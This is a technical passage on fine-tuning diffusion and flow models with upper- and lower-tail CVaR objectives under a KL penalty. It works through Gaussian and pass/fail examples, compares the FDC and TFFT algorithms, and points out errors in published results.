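p*(x) = p0(x) · exp( g(x)/λ ) / Z

For the average reward, this rule is the earlier result that all outputs have equal regularised rewards under a tilted distribution. For other objectives, g usually depends on p*, so the rule is an equation that we still have to solve for p*. With CVaR, the only unknown in g is the number t*, which is why fixing t made the problem easy.

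The rule also applies when the objective is the average reward minus the variance. De Santi and colleagues give the first variation of this objective, which is r(x) − (r(x) − m)² up to a constant, where m is the average reward under p*. This exponent peaks at a reward half a point above m, and beyond that peak, outputs with higher rewards get smaller boosts. Under either CVaR objective, a higher reward never reduces an output's boost.

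The exponential form comes from the KL penalty, whatever the objective. Bobrin and colleagues also solve the problem for other penalties, including the half-Pearson divergence, which is the average of ½(p/p0 − 1)² under the base distribution. The ratio p*(x)/p0(x) is then (1 + (g(x) − ν)/λ)+, where the constant ν makes the probabilities sum to one. This ratio grows linearly with g instead of exponentially, and can be exactly zero.

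### The reweighting inside CVaR

CVaR reweights outputs even when it is only used to measure a distribution, before any fine-tuning. To compute the upper-tail average, one can multiply each output's probability by 1/q if it is in the tail and by zero otherwise, then take the ordinary average. For the ten-output model with q = 0.25, the outputs scoring 10 and 9 get a weight of 4, the output scoring 8 gets a weight of 2 because only half of it counts, and the rest get zero. The average is again 9.2.

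Among all weights between 0 and 1/q that average to one, these give the highest average reward. The upper-tail CVaR is therefore the maximum of the average of w · r over all such weights w, and the lower-tail CVaR is the minimum. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) derives this from the threshold formula. For any allowed weights and any t,

average of w · r = t + average of w · (r − t) ≤ t + average of (r − t)+ / q

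because w is never negative and never exceeds 1/q. No allowed weights can therefore beat the minimum over t, and the tail weights reach it.

The lower-tail average is a guaranteed minimum for the average reward when conditions change within a certain limit. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes CVaR as the expected value under the worst distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely. If a model has a lower-tail average of 5 at q = 0.2, its average reward will stay at 5 or above under any change that makes no output more than five times as likely.

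These internal weights differ from the ratio p*(x)/p0(x), which describes how fine-tuning changes the model. The internal weights for the upper tail are zero outside the tail and the same for every output well inside it, however good the output is, whereas the ratio is never zero and keeps growing with the reward above t*. A developer who kept only the best fifth of the base model's outputs would apply the internal weights directly to the base model, at a KL divergence of log 5 ≈ 1.61. In the uniform example with λ = 5, this filtered model would have an upper-tail average of 9.8 and a penalty of 8.05, so its objective would be 1.75, compared with 9.00 for the unchanged base model and 9.33 for the optimal distribution.

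## What happens to the best and worst outputs under each objective?

When rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, exponential tilting raises all of them by the same amount. The lower-tail solution removes nearly all of the worst outputs, while the upper-tail solution leaves most outputs unchanged and moves a minority to very high rewards. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, an example that can be solved exactly.

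### A Gaussian example

The base model draws two coordinates from independent standard Gaussians, and the reward is their sum, so rewards are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2 (standard deviation 1.41). The settings are λ = 1 and q = 0.2. Each solution multiplies a point's base probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the reward distribution is enough to compute every quantity, including the KL divergence.

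| Distribution | Average | Best fifth | Worst fifth | Share of negative rewards | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1.98 | −1.98 | 50% | 0 |
| Exponential tilt | 2.00 | 3.98 | 0.02 | 7.9% | 1.00 |
| Lower-tail solution | 2.00 | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.02% | 1.44 |
| Upper-tail solution | 2.00 | 10.00 | −1.80 | 40% | 4.50 |

The best fifth of any Gaussian averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.98 here. Tilting shifts the whole Gaussian up by σ²/λ = 2, so both tail averages rise by 2.

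For the two tail solutions, the exponent has a slope of 1/(λq) = 5 on one side of the threshold. Multiplying the base density by exp(5r) and completing the square gives e²⁵ times the density of a Gaussian with mean 10 and variance 2. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z. The upper-tail row then takes five steps:

1. Before rescaling, the outputs below t have a total weight of Φ(t/√2), and those above it have a total weight of exp(25 − 5t) · Φ((10 − t)/√2).
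2. A fifth of the new distribution must lie above t*, so the second weight must be a quarter of the first. Both Φ terms turn out to be within 0.1% of 1, so exp(25 − 5t*) ≈ 1/4. This gives t* ≈ (25 + log 4)/5 ≈ 5.28, and the two weights add up to Z ≈ 1.25.
3. The outputs above t* follow the Gaussian around 10, minus a negligible piece below 5.28. Their average is 10.00.
4. The other 80% follow the base model's Gaussian, minus a negligible piece above 5.28. The worst fifth of all outputs is the worst quarter of this group, with an average of −1.80.
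5. The KL divergence is the average exponent minus log Z. The exponent averages 5 · 0.2 · (10.00 − 5.28) = 4.72 and log Z is 0.22, so the divergence is 4.50.

The lower-tail row works the same way, except that the threshold has no simple formula:

1. The outputs above t have a total weight of 1 − Φ(t/√2), and those below it have exp(25 − 5t) · Φ((t − 10)/√2).
2. The second weight must again be a quarter of the first. A numerical search gives t* ≈ 1.46, with weights of 0.151 and 0.038, so Z ≈ 0.189. With Gaussian rewards, no other threshold satisfies the condition.
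3. The worst fifth is the small piece of the Gaussian around 10 that lies below 1.46. Its average is 1.23.
4. The best fifth consists of the base model's best 3.8%, because 0.2 · 0.189 ≈ 0.038. Its average is 3.08.
5. The exponent averages −5 · 0.2 · (1.46 − 1.23) ≈ −0.22, and subtracting log Z adds 1.66. The divergence is 1.44.

### Why the three averages are equal

It may seem odd that all three objectives raise the average reward by exactly 2, since only the first one aims at the average. The reason is a property of the Gaussian. Write h(r) for the exponent, so that the new reward density is proportional to exp(−r²/(2σ²) + h(r)). The derivative of this density is the density itself times h′(r) − r/σ². The density vanishes at both ends, so its derivative integrates to zero, which means that

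average of r = σ² · average of h′(r)

where both averages are under the new distribution. For exponential tilting, the slope h′ is 1/λ everywhere. For either tail solution, it is 1/(λq) for a fraction q of the outputs and zero for the rest, which again averages 1/λ. The average reward is therefore σ²/λ = 2 in all three cases, whatever the tail fraction.

Other reward distributions do not have this property. In the earlier example with rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 10, λ = 5 and q = 0.2, the average rises from 5 to 6.57 under exponential tilting, to 7.41 under the lower-tail solution, and to only 5.44 under the upper-tail solution. The upper-tail solution raises the average least because the best outputs are already close to the maximum of 10 and can't improve much. The lower-tail solution raises the average more than tilting does, but only by moving further from the base model. No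 distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model has a higher average than a tilted one.

### How the shapes differ

The lower-tail solution nearly cuts off the distribution below a reward of 1.46. Above that threshold, its density is 5.3 times the base density. Below it, the density falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 0.23 points of reward, so the worst fifth of outputs are on average only 0.22 below the threshold. About one output in 5,000 has a negative reward, compared with one in 13 under exponential tilting. However, the upper tail is weaker, because outputs scoring 5 have their density multiplied by the same factor as outputs scoring 2.

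Filtering, or discarding every output below some cutoff, can also produce a sharp lower edge. A cutoff of 1.01 gives the same KL divergence as the lower-tail solution, 1.44. The remaining outputs average 1.84, and their worst fifth averages 1.13. Both averages are slightly higher for the lower-tail solution, which keeps a few outputs below its threshold so that it can move more probability away from the region just above 1.

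Under the upper-tail solution, about 80% of outputs look like those of the base model, and the other 20% form a separate cluster around a reward of 10. The median reward rises only from 0 to 0.45, and 40% of rewards are still negative. The worst fifth improves only from −1.98 to −1.80, because the new cluster takes probability from all the old outputs in proportion to their original probability.

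Such a split raises the average of the best fifth with the smallest increase in KL divergence. Moving the whole Gaussian up by m points gives a KL divergence of m²/4. Moving a randomly chosen fifth of it by the same distance gives about a fifth as much, m²/20, minus a constant of 0.50. Once the two groups are well separated, the moved group is the best fifth, so its average is m. With λ = 1, the best distance maximises m − m²/20, which gives m = 10. Moving the other four fifths as well would greatly increase the KL divergence but raise the best-fifth average only a little further.

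Almost all of the divergence comes from the cluster at a reward of 10. Its outputs are typically about 14 billion times as likely as under the base model, which produces a reward of 10 or more about once in 1.3 trillion draws. A reward model's scores may look Gaussian near the middle but not seven standard deviations out, and many rewards have a maximum well below that point. The cluster is therefore correct for the ideal Gaussian problem but is not a realistic forecast for an image or molecule generator.

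A weaker push, with λ = 5 and the same tail fraction, does not create a separate cluster. The threshold is 1.87, and the solution raises the share of outputs above it from 9% to 20%. The tail follows a Gaussian centred at 2 instead of 10, so it blends into the rest of the distribution. The best fifth averages 3.04, the overall average is 0.40, and the worst fifth averages −1.88. In general, the tail's Gaussian is centred σ/(λq) standard deviations above the base average, which is 7.1 for λ = 1 and 1.4 for λ = 5.

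### Comparison at the same KL divergence

The three objectives penalize divergence at the same rate, λ, but their solutions diverge from the base model by different amounts. The upper-tail solution's KL divergence from the base model is 4.5 times that of the exponential tilt. To isolate the effect of a tail objective, one should compare each tail solution with a stronger exponential tilt that has the same KL divergence.

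The stronger tilt is the right benchmark because no distribution with the same or a smaller KL divergence has a higher average reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) uses this fact to calculate the largest possible gain in average reward at any given KL divergence. For Gaussian rewards, this gain is √(2σ² · KL). With σ² = 2, a divergence of 1.44 allows a gain of 2.40, which the tilt with λ = 0.83 achieves, and a divergence of 4.50 allows a gain of 4.24, which the tilt with λ = 0.47 achieves.

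| Distribution | KL divergence | Average | Best fifth | Worst fifth | Share of negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-tail solution | 1.44 | 2.00 | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.02% |
| Exponential tilt | 1.44 | 2.40 | 4.38 | 0.42 | 4.5% |
| Upper-tail solution | 4.50 | 2.00 | 10.00 | −1.80 | 40% |
| Exponential tilt | 4.50 | 4.24 | 6.22 | 2.26 | 0.1% |

The lower-tail solution improves the worst fifth of outputs by 0.81 relative to the matching tilt, but it lowers the average by 0.40 and the best fifth by 1.30. It could suit a developer who mainly fears failures, since it makes negative rewards about 200 times rarer.

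The upper-tail solution raises the reward of the best fifth of outputs by 3.78, but lowers the average by 2.24 and the reward of the worst fifth by 4.06. A user who looks at one output at a time would usually be far better off with the tilt, whose median reward is 4.24, compared with 0.45 for the upper-tail solution. The upper-tail solution makes sense only if the user can generate many outputs and pick out the good ones.

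Each of the three solutions is optimal for its own objective among distributions with the same divergence. For example, no distribution with the same divergence as the lower-tail solution can have a higher worst-fifth average, because it would then score higher on the penalised lower-tail objective, which the lower-tail solution already maximises. The gains over the tilt in the table are therefore the largest that any method could achieve at those divergences.

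Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the gain has an upper bound of this square-root form whenever the base model's rewards have sub-Gaussian tails, even if the rewards are not Gaussian. Sub-Gaussian tails fall off at least as fast as those of some Gaussian. The bound applies to the average gain over all outputs, so it does not conflict with the upper-tail solution's gain of 8.02 in the best fifth.

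Trained models can fall well short of these ideal distributions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested language models on safety and summarisation and found that three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) gained substantially less reward than the maximum possible at the same divergence. If a tail method beats an ordinarily fine-tuned model, part of its advantage may come from how poorly the ordinary model approximates the exponentially tilted distribution.

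### Why the published figures differ

Wang and colleagues also give results for this example, and most of them agree with the exact values:

| Distribution | Average: published / exact | Best fifth: published / exact | Worst fifth: published / exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.00 / 0 | 1.99 / 1.98 | −1.98 / −1.98 |
| Exponential tilt | 2.03 / 2.00 | 4.06 / 3.98 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Lower-tail solution | 2.00 / 2.00 | 3.08 / 3.08 | 1.23 / 1.23 |
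| Upper-tail solution | 1.26 / 2.00 | 6.31 / 10.00 | −1.80 / −1.80 |

The two large discrepancies, both in the upper-tail row, come from one error. If the best fifth averages 6.31 and the other 80% average about zero, the overall average is 0.2 · 6.31 = 1.26, so we only need to explain why the best fifth averages 6.31 instead of 10.

The likely cause is how Wang and colleagues computed the figures. They drew 10,000 points from the base model and reweighted them to represent each solution, a technique called importance sampling, rather than training a model for this example. Reweighting changes how much each point counts but adds no new points, so the best-fifth average cannot exceed the highest reward in the sample. For 10,000 draws, that maximum is usually about 5.4, well below 10.

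A sample of that size would usually give a best-fifth average slightly above 5. Only about one in 25 sets of 10,000 draws contains any reward above 6.31, so the published figure must have come from either a lucky sample or a larger one used for the final evaluation. The explanation holds either way, because even a million draws would rarely contain a reward above 7.5.

According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015), the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that supplies the draws, provided the logarithms of the weights do not vary too much. That is about 3 draws for the exponential tilt and about 4 for the lower-tail solution, so 10,000 are plenty even for a precise estimate.

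For the upper-tail solution, the same formula gives e^4.5 ≈ 90 draws, which is far too low. The rule's condition fails because the log-weights fall into two groups, about −0.2 for most outputs and about 23 for the cluster around 10. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for rare events, which uses only the divergence of the relevant part of the target. The cluster has a divergence of 10²/(2 · 2) = 25 from the base model, which implies about e²⁵ ≈ 70 billion draws. The log-weights within the cluster have a standard deviation of 7, so this estimate could be off by a factor of about a thousand in either direction, but even the low end is tens of millions of draws.

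A simple check can reveal the problem even when the exact answer is unknown. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest computing the share of the total weight held by the heaviest draw, averaging it over repeated samples, and accepting the sample size only if that average is small, for example below 1%. With 10,000 base draws and the upper-tail weights, one draw typically holds around a tenth of the total weight. The more common check estimates the variance from the same draws, so it can wrongly suggest that the sample is large enough when the important draws are missing.

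The standard remedy is to draw more points where most of the target's probability lies. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) study this problem for rare events in noisy physical systems, where direct sampling mostly misses the event. The classical method shifts the sampling distribution towards the most likely version of the event, then weights the samples to correct for the shift. They proved that this method's relative error still grows slowly as the event becomes rarer, and that accounting for the shape of the event's boundary can remove this growth.

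A simpler method is enough for the Gaussian example. We can draw half of the rewards from the base Gaussian and half from a Gaussian with mean 10 and variance 2, then weight each draw by its density under the upper-tail solution divided by its density under this mixture. No weight exceeds about 1.6, and a few thousand weighted draws give an average close to 2 and a best-fifth average close to 10.

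The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a corrected table. The error does not affect their formula for the upper-tail solution, but it changes what the example shows. According to the published figures, the upper-tail objective has an average reward 0.77 points lower than exponential tilting at the same λ. In the exact solution, its average reward is no lower, but its KL divergence is 4.50 instead of 1.00.

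## How is a diffusion or flow model trained on a tail objective?

Two published algorithms train flow models towards the tail solutions, and both reduce the problem to ordinary fine-tuning on a pseudo-reward. De Santi and colleagues measure the threshold on the current model and update it several times during training, while Wang and colleagues calculate its final value before training starts. Both teams use Adjoint Matching for the fine-tuning, but any method that maximises average reward minus a KL penalty would work.

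### Flow Density Control

Flow Density Control (FDC), the method of De Santi and colleagues, is a form of gradient ascent on distributions. The first variation serves as the gradient, and each fine-tuning run is one step. For the upper-tail average, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the pretrained model.
2. Generate outputs from the current model, score them, and set t to the reward that a fraction q of them exceed.
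3. Give each output x the pseudo-reward (r(x) − t)+ / q − λ · log( p(x)/p0(x) ), where p is the current model.
4. Fine-tune the current model on this pseudo-reward, with a KL penalty of weight η for leaving the current model.
5. Return to step 2, for K rounds in total.

For the lower tail, t is the reward that a fraction q of the outputs fall below, and −(t − r)+ / q replaces the first term of the pseudo-reward. The logarithm in step 3 accounts for the penalty for leaving the base model. The separate penalty in step 4 keeps the model from moving far in each round, because the first variation is accurate only near the current model. A larger η means smaller steps.

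Wang and colleagues worked out what one round does if the fine-tuning is exact. The model always remains the base distribution multiplied by an exponential, and their formula simplifies to a rule for the exponent:

new exponent = (1 − λ/η) · old exponent + (λ/η) · (r − t)+ / (λq)

Each round thus takes a weighted average of the old exponent and the one given by the current threshold. The old exponent gets no weight if η = λ and half the weight if η = 2λ.

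### Tail-aware Flow Fine-Tuning

Wang and colleagues avoid the repeated rounds with Tail-aware Flow Fine-Tuning (TFFT), which has two stages. The first finds the threshold and the second trains the model:

1. Generate a large batch of outputs from the base model and store their rewards.
2. Find t* from the stored rewards. For the upper tail, minimise t + λ · log( average of exp( (r − t)+ / (λq) ) ). For the lower tail, maximise t + λ · log( average of exp( −(t − r)+ / (λq) ) ).
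3. Fix the pseudo-reward at (r − t*)+ / q for the upper tail or −(t* − r)+ / q for the lower tail.
4. Fine-tune the base model once on this pseudo-reward, with a KL penalty of weight λ.

Step 2 involves no training and solves for only one number, so it takes little time once the rewards are available. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 stored outputs in both their image and molecule experiments.

A small numerical error in the threshold has little effect on the target distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that an error of δ gives a KL divergence of at most 2δ/(λq) between the correct target and the approximate one. For small errors the divergence is much lower, about ½ · q(1 − q) · (δ/(λq))². In the earlier example with rewards uniform between 0 and 10, λ = 5 and q = 0.2, an error of 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.0008, while the bound is 0.2.

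Both stages must use the same reward scale. In the image experiment, Wang and colleagues multiply ImageReward by 100 and set λ to 1, which is equivalent to λ = 0.01 on the original scale. They report a threshold of about 0.70. The lower-tail expression in step 2 never exceeds t, and when t equals M, the highest reward among the 10,000 stored images, it is at least M − 0.01 · log 10,000, or about M − 0.09. The best threshold must therefore be within about 0.09 of M. A value of 0.70 is much closer to what λ = 1 gives without the factor of 100 (about 0.8 if rewards are roughly Gaussian), so the two stages probably used different scales. If so, training penalised images below 0.70 very heavily, but that floor was lower than the one the formula gives.

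In text-to-image models, fine-tuning cannot make easy prompts more common, and each prompt has its own Z. If the tail covers the images for all prompts together, step 2 should therefore average log Z over the prompts instead of taking the logarithm of one pooled average. Estimating each Z requires several images per prompt.

### The moving threshold

The TFFT target is a fixed point of FDC, so an exact round of FDC leaves it unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove this for the upper tail, and the averaging rule makes the proof short. Under the optimal distribution, the exponent is (r − t*)+ / (λq) and the quantile is t*. With t* as the threshold, the new exponent equals the model's current one, so averaging them changes nothing. The same argument works for the lower tail.

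However, a fixed point is not necessarily one that the algorithm reaches. When fine-tuning pushes more outputs above the threshold, the quantile rises, so the next round rewards fewer outputs and the quantile drops again. Wang and colleagues call this a "moving target". The uniform example shows how much the step size matters (t* is 8.83):

| Round | Threshold, η = λ | Threshold, η = 2λ |
|---|---|---|
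| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 9.51 | 8.91 |
| 3 | 8.12 | 8.82 |
| 4 | 9.46 | 8.83 |
| Later | alternates between 8.15 and 9.45 | 8.83 |

The threshold never converges with full steps, even though every round is exact, but with half steps it is nearly correct after three rounds. In this example, the threshold converges only if η is above about 1.4λ. This minimum is higher when few outputs score near the threshold, because a small shift in probability then moves the quantile a long way.

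Wang and colleagues also ran FDC on a two-dimensional grid, where they could compute each round without training a network. They increased η from round to round. The thresholds oscillated at first, but the distributions converged to the TFFT target.

De Santi and colleagues prove two convergence results. The first assumes a concave objective, exact estimates and exact fine-tuning. After K rounds with η = L, the objective is then within

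(L − l)/K · KL(p* ‖ p0)

of its best value. Here L and l are upper and lower limits on how strongly the objective curves, measured relative to the KL divergence. For ordinary expected-reward fine-tuning, both equal λ, so the bound is zero after a single round. For a tail average, L is larger, and it can be very large if few outputs score near the threshold.

Their second result allows non-concave objectives and noisy, biased fine-tuning. It guarantees only that the model approaches a stationary point, where no small change improves the objective to first order. It also requires the errors to shrink to zero and the steps to shrink at a suitable rate. The guarantee applies in the limit of many rounds, so it offers little assurance for the two to ten rounds used in most of their tail experiments.

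### How much the extra rounds cost

If every round is a full fine-tuning run, FDC takes K times as much compute as TFFT. The gap can be smaller in practice because the rounds need not be accurate. De Santi and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional problem with narrow strips of very high cost, aiming to reduce the average cost of the worst 1% of samples. Two rounds of 1,000 training steps lowered that average from about 254 to 90 in a total of 88 seconds. Three rounds of 100 steps reached the same value in 15 seconds. For molecules, they used ten rounds of two steps.

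More rounds do not always improve the result. When De Santi and colleagues doubled η to 20 in the same problem, the worst-case cost after rounds one to six was 241, 167, 289, 271, 85 and 97. The moving threshold may explain the rise after the second round. Chance may also have contributed, because each figure comes from 1,000 samples and the worst 1% contains only about ten.

Bobrin and colleagues re-ran FDC and TFFT on small molecules. FDC took 1.4 days and TFFT took 0.6 days, compared with 0.5 days for ordinary Adjoint Matching and about an hour for their own method. Their method finds the threshold as TFFT does, then calculates a weight for each stored output from the base model and trains the model to reproduce the weighted collection. It needs no reward gradients and does not generate new outputs during training.

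*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) instead leaves the diffusion model frozen and applies the lower-tail pseudo-reward while the model generates an image. At each denoising step, the sampler produces several candidates and favours those with better predicted outcomes. This suits users who cannot access the model's weights or whose goals change often, but every image takes more computation.

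FDC has the advantage that it can handle any objective whose first variation one can estimate, such as the diversity of the outputs. TFFT relies on the threshold formula, which is specific to CVaR.

### When the samples miss the tail

TFFT chooses its threshold from base outputs, which may include nothing from the region that the upper-tail objective targets. In the earlier Gaussian example, with λ = 1 and q = 0.2, the correct threshold is 5.28. But 10,000 base outputs include nothing from the cluster around a reward of 10, so minimising the threshold objective on them typically gives about 3.9.

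An error of 1.4 is large because the exponent is measured in units of λq, and 1.4 is seven times λq. The tilt for a threshold of 3.9 would move more than 99% of outputs into the cluster instead of 20%. The KL divergence would be about 25 instead of 4.5, and the penalised objective would be about −13, compared with 5.5 for the correct solution and 2.0 for the unchanged base model.

Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards are bounded, the error from using a finite sample of N stored outputs shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Their proof bounds the bias in the estimated tail share by Ξ³/(4N), where Ξ is the ratio between the largest and smallest possible weights. In the uniform example, Ξ is about 3.2 at the best threshold, so 10,000 outputs are ample. If the best output had 20,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the bound with the same number of outputs would be 200 million, which is uninformative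 because the share must lie between 0 and 1.

A second difficulty is that the upper-tail pseudo-reward and its gradient are both zero for every output below t*. At the points those outputs passed through, Adjoint Matching then pulls the velocity field back towards the pretrained one, with no signal showing which direction leads to better outputs. At the start of training, fewer than a fraction q of the outputs lie above t*, because t* is a quantile of the finished model. If batches are small, many may contain no output above t*. When Bobrin and colleagues reconstructed TFFT for the best 0.2% of small molecules, they found that its tail-reward gradients were inactive.

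Wang and colleagues deal with this by shrinking q gradually. In their molecule experiment, q starts at 1, which is ordinary expected-reward fine-tuning, and falls to 0.1 during the run. The table shows how this would work in the uniform example with λ = 5. The last column uses their batch size of eight.

| Tail fraction q | Threshold t* | Base outputs above t* | Chance that a batch from the base model has none |
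|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.73 | 33% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 8.83 | 12% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 9.43 | 6% | 63% |

Training on the larger fractions raises rewards in general, so by the time the threshold becomes strict, more of the model's outputs exceed it than the base model's would have. The threshold changes on a preset schedule rather than in response to the model, so it cannot oscillate as in FDC.

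Gradual shrinking makes the training signal denser, but it cannot correct a threshold that came from an unrepresentative sample. It also leaves fewer training steps for the final objective. The molecule run had only 120 steps, and many used tail fractions larger than the intended 0.1. Very small tails remained difficult. In a separate test with five runs per setting, the standard deviation in the share of chemically valid molecules was about 4 percentage points for q = 0.1 and 28 for q = 0.01.

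FDC is less vulnerable here because it measures the quantile on new outputs from the current model, so about a fraction q of them always lie above the threshold and provide a gradient. As the model improves, its outputs also cover rewards that the base model almost never reached. One could combine the methods by running TFFT once, drawing new outputs from the result, and recalculating the threshold with weights that correct for the change of model.

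The lower tail causes neither problem. Bad outputs are common at the start of training (about 60% of base outputs score below t* in the uniform example) and become rare only as training succeeds. The lower tail has a different weakness in the shape of its objective.

### Which tail average is concave?

Suppose a model answers correctly (reward 1) with probability s and incorrectly (reward 0) otherwise. Changing s amounts to mixing a model that always scores 1 with one that always scores 0. The two tail averages are

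upper-tail average = s/q, up to a maximum of 1

lower-tail average = 1 − (1 − s)/q, but never below 0

With q = 0.2, the upper-tail average rises steadily until s reaches 0.2 and then stays at 1. The lower-tail average stays at 0 until s reaches 0.8 and then rises. The upper-tail curve is concave because its slope never increases, and the lower-tail curve is convex.

This follows in general from the threshold formula. For any fixed t, the expression inside the formula is linear in the distribution. The upper-tail average is a minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave, while the lower-tail average is a maximum of such functions, so it is convex. Shapiro and Li (2026) use this argument for the average of the largest values in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* and illustrate it with the same 0/1 case. Bobrin and colleagues classify both tails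 in the same way.

The fast convergence result of De Santi and colleagues can cover only the upper tail, although their table, which has the reversed labels mentioned earlier, assigns it to the lower tail. Anyone training on the lower tail has to rely on their weaker result about stationary points. Their appendix also writes the lower-tail formula with a minimum over t where it needs a maximum. As written, its value would be minus infinity for any q below 1, because raising t lowers the expression without limit.

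### A threshold objective with two peaks

The same question arises when TFFT searches for t*. Wang and colleagues state that the threshold objective is strictly convex for the upper tail, which is correct in substance, and strictly concave for the lower tail, which is not true in general. If both claims held, any threshold with zero slope would be the unique best one for its tail, and a simple gradient search would always find it.

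For the lower tail, the slope of the objective is 1 − P/q, where P is the share of outputs below t under the tilt for that t. Raising t slightly has two effects on P. It strengthens the penalty on every output below t, which lowers P at the rate P(1 − P)/(λq). It also moves the boundary past some outputs that used to be above it, which raises P at the rate f, the density of rewards at t under the same tilt. The second derivative of the objective is therefore

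P(1 − P)/(λq²) − f/q

The objective is concave where this is negative, which requires enough outputs with rewards near t. In a gap between two clusters of rewards, f is zero and the objective is convex. The proof by Wang and colleagues omits the term for the boundary's movement and gives the remaining term the wrong sign. In the upper-tail case, both terms are positive, so the objective is convex with or without the omitted term.

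Liang and Yu derived the correct condition independently, in terms of costs instead of rewards. They also proved that the problem disappears if the base density is log-concave and the cost is a bounded convex function of the output. A log-concave density has a concave logarithm, so it cannot have separate clusters. Applied to the rewards themselves, their result implies that the lower-tail threshold objective is concave whenever the reward distribution has a log-concave density on a bounded range, as the uniform distribution does. The objective is also concave for a Gaussian.

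Two clusters are enough to break the claim. Suppose that half of the base model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the other half between 1 and 1.1, with λ = 1.5 and q = 0.2. These rewards are bounded and continuous, as Wang and colleagues assume. Three thresholds have zero slope:

| Threshold | Objective | Type | Outputs in the low cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.021 | lower peak | 49% |
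| 0.47 | −0.238 | bottom of the valley | 20% |
| 1.02 | 0.029 | higher peak | 4% |

A gradient search over the threshold that starts below 0.47 ends at 0.04. The resulting model is almost identical to the base model, although the best distribution would nearly eliminate low-scoring outputs. FDC has the same problem because its first threshold is the base quantile, 0.04, and later rounds hardly move it.

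Liang and Yu address this by adding a quadratic penalty for thresholds far from a chosen centre. If the penalty is strong enough, only one peak remains and a simple search finds it, but that peak may not be where the original objective is highest. In the two-cluster example with a centre of 0.5, the weakest penalty that guarantees a single peak puts the threshold at about 0.55, where the original objective is −0.23, close to the bottom of the valley.

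A grid search is safer and takes less computation. It evaluates the objective at many thresholds across the range of stored rewards and keeps the best. Bobrin and colleagues prove that for a finite set of stored outputs, one of the observed rewards is always a best lower-tail threshold, so it is enough to try each of them. This is because f is zero between neighbouring observed rewards, which makes the objective's second derivative positive there, so its highest point on each interval is at one of the ends. After sorting the rewards, a computer can use running totals to evaluate all 10,000 candidates in a fraction of a second.

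### Pass or fail

Clusters are most extreme when an output can only pass or fail, as with code that must pass a test. In the earlier example, where the base model fails half the time and q = 0.2, the best distribution jumps at a λ of about 1.52 from the unchanged base model to one that rarely fails.

The threshold objective has two peaks, at t = 0 and t = 1. For t = 0, the pseudo-reward is zero for every output, so nothing changes. For t = 1, it is −1/q for a failure and 0 for a pass, which is equivalent to the ordinary reward multiplied by 1/q. Lower-tail fine-tuning then gives the same result as exponential tilting with λ replaced by λq. The failure rate is 1/(1 + exp(1/(λq))), and the objective is

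1 + λ · log( ½ + ½ · exp(−1/(λq)) )

The jump takes place where this equals zero, the value for the unchanged model.

| λ | Failure rate, lower-tail solution | Failure rate, exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 42% |
| 1.53 | 50% | 34% |
| 1.52 | 3.6% | 34% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 12% |

With exponential tilting, the model changes smoothly with λ, so a developer can adjust λ by trial and error. With the lower-tail objective, changing λ by less than one per cent can change the failure rate from one in two to one in 28. This jump occurs only if the base model's failure rate is above q. If it is below q, the model improves smoothly as λ falls.

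In this case, FDC measures the base model's quantile as 0 and gives every output a pseudo-reward of zero, so training leaves the base model unchanged, however small λ is. TFFT with a grid search compares both peaks and finds the better one.

The upper-tail objective has the opposite limitation. With q = 0.2, once a fifth of the outputs pass, the best fifth scores 1 and raising the pass rate further doesn't increase the objective. If the base model passes 1% of the time, fine-tuning raises the pass rate to at most 20%, even with a very small λ.

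## What have experiments on images, molecules and rare events shown?

Tail objectives have usually moved rewards in the direction the theory predicts, but on real image and molecule models, the gains over expected-reward fine-tuning are small compared with their uncertainty. Most of the evidence comes from two papers with overlapping authors, by De Santi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Both use Adjoint Matching as the expected-reward method, and neither compares models at the same KL divergence from the base model.

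### Maps with hidden extremes

De Santi and colleagues designed two maps on which improving the average and improving the tail require moving in opposite directions. On the first, every point of a plane has a cost, and the base model produces points on a high-cost plateau. The area to the left has a moderate cost throughout. The area to the right mostly has a lower cost than the left, but narrow stripes of extreme cost cross it. Expected-reward fine-tuning moved the points right, while FDC, which optimised for the worst 1% of points, moved them left.

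On the second map, the base model starts on a plateau of medium reward. A slightly better area lies to the left, and a poor area to the right contains thin lines of extreme reward. Expected-reward fine-tuning moved the model left, while FDC, now set to optimize the best 1% of samples, moved it right. The table gives the run the paper illustrates, then the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

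| | Average cost of the worst 1% (first map) | Average reward of the best 1% (second map) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 262.5; 256.8 ± 8.2 | 66.6; 59.6 ± 7.5 |
| Expected-reward fine-tuning | 288.2; 225.3 ± 78.9 | 55.5; 56.7 ± 2.7 |
| FDC, two rounds | 90.0; 90.0 ± 0.05 | 596.1; 452.5 ± 250.0 |

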